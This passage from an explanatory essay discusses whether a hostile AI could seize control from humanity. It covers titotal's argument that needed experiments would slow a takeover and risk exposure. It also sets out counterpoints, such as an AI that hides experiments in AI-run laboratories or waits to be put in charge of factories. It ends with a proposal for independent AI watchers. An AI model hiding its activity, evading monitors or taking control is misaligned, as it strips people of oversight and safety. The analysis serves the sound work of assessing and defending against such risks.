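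Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI suggests first asking what a billion AIs could do if they only matched the best human experts. If they could develop a technology in a few years, smarter AIs could too. If analysts find no way for them to do it, smarter AIs still might, because the analysts may have missed a route. But the analysts would at least learn which step is the obstacle, and whether it needs more thought or more time in a laboratory.

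### A hostile AI that has to experiment

How much physical testing slows technology affects whether an AI could seize control from people. titotal, the computational physicist who answered Yudkowsky's falling-apple example, has also considered an AI that tries to do so with technology nobody has built before. If the AI could work out every detail in advance, it might need only days or weeks, leaving people almost no time to react. titotal argues that it probably couldn't work out every detail, because exact calculations take too long, approximate ones make errors, and the AI would lack information about the particular people and places its plan depended on.

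The AI would then have to run experiments. These take time, and the AI may first have to acquire equipment and persuade people to help. It would also make mistakes, and might not be able to undo them all. People could also notice any of the experiments. If each test independently has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the AI, the chance of exposure is 14 per cent over 3 tests and 64 per cent over 20.

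One much-discussed scenario has several unfamiliar technologies working with almost no testing. titotal put the chance that at least one step in it could not be solved by calculation above 99 per cent, but also says that this doesn't rule out every AI takeover and that some of the steps lie outside a physicist's expertise.

Those who agree with Yudkowsky can reply that the AI might need very few tests, because it could learn a great deal from published measurements and prefer plans that tolerate errors. They can also reply that it might not need any new technology. titotal's argument is weakest against this second reply, because existing technology has already been tested. An AI that has to hide can't run the thousands of parallel experiments that would speed up open research, but a few odd experiments would be harder to spot if AI systems already ran most laboratories.

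A patient AI could avoid the problem by waiting until people put it in charge of factories and robots. Forethought warns that, other things being equal, faster industrial growth would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover involve controlling new physical infrastructure. So robots that could remove the delay in developing medicines might also leave people less protected from a takeover.

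Weak links slow progress more than they protect people from damage. Jones points out that building something useful requires every link in a chain to work, while breaking one link can be enough to do great harm. An AI that excelled only at software might hardly speed up drug development, but it could still be very dangerous if someone used it to attack computer systems.

titotal suggests watching for unexplained experiments by AI, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. That would be most useful while an AI still needs many slow tests and has to ask people to run them, and it would require watchers that were not themselves working with the AI.
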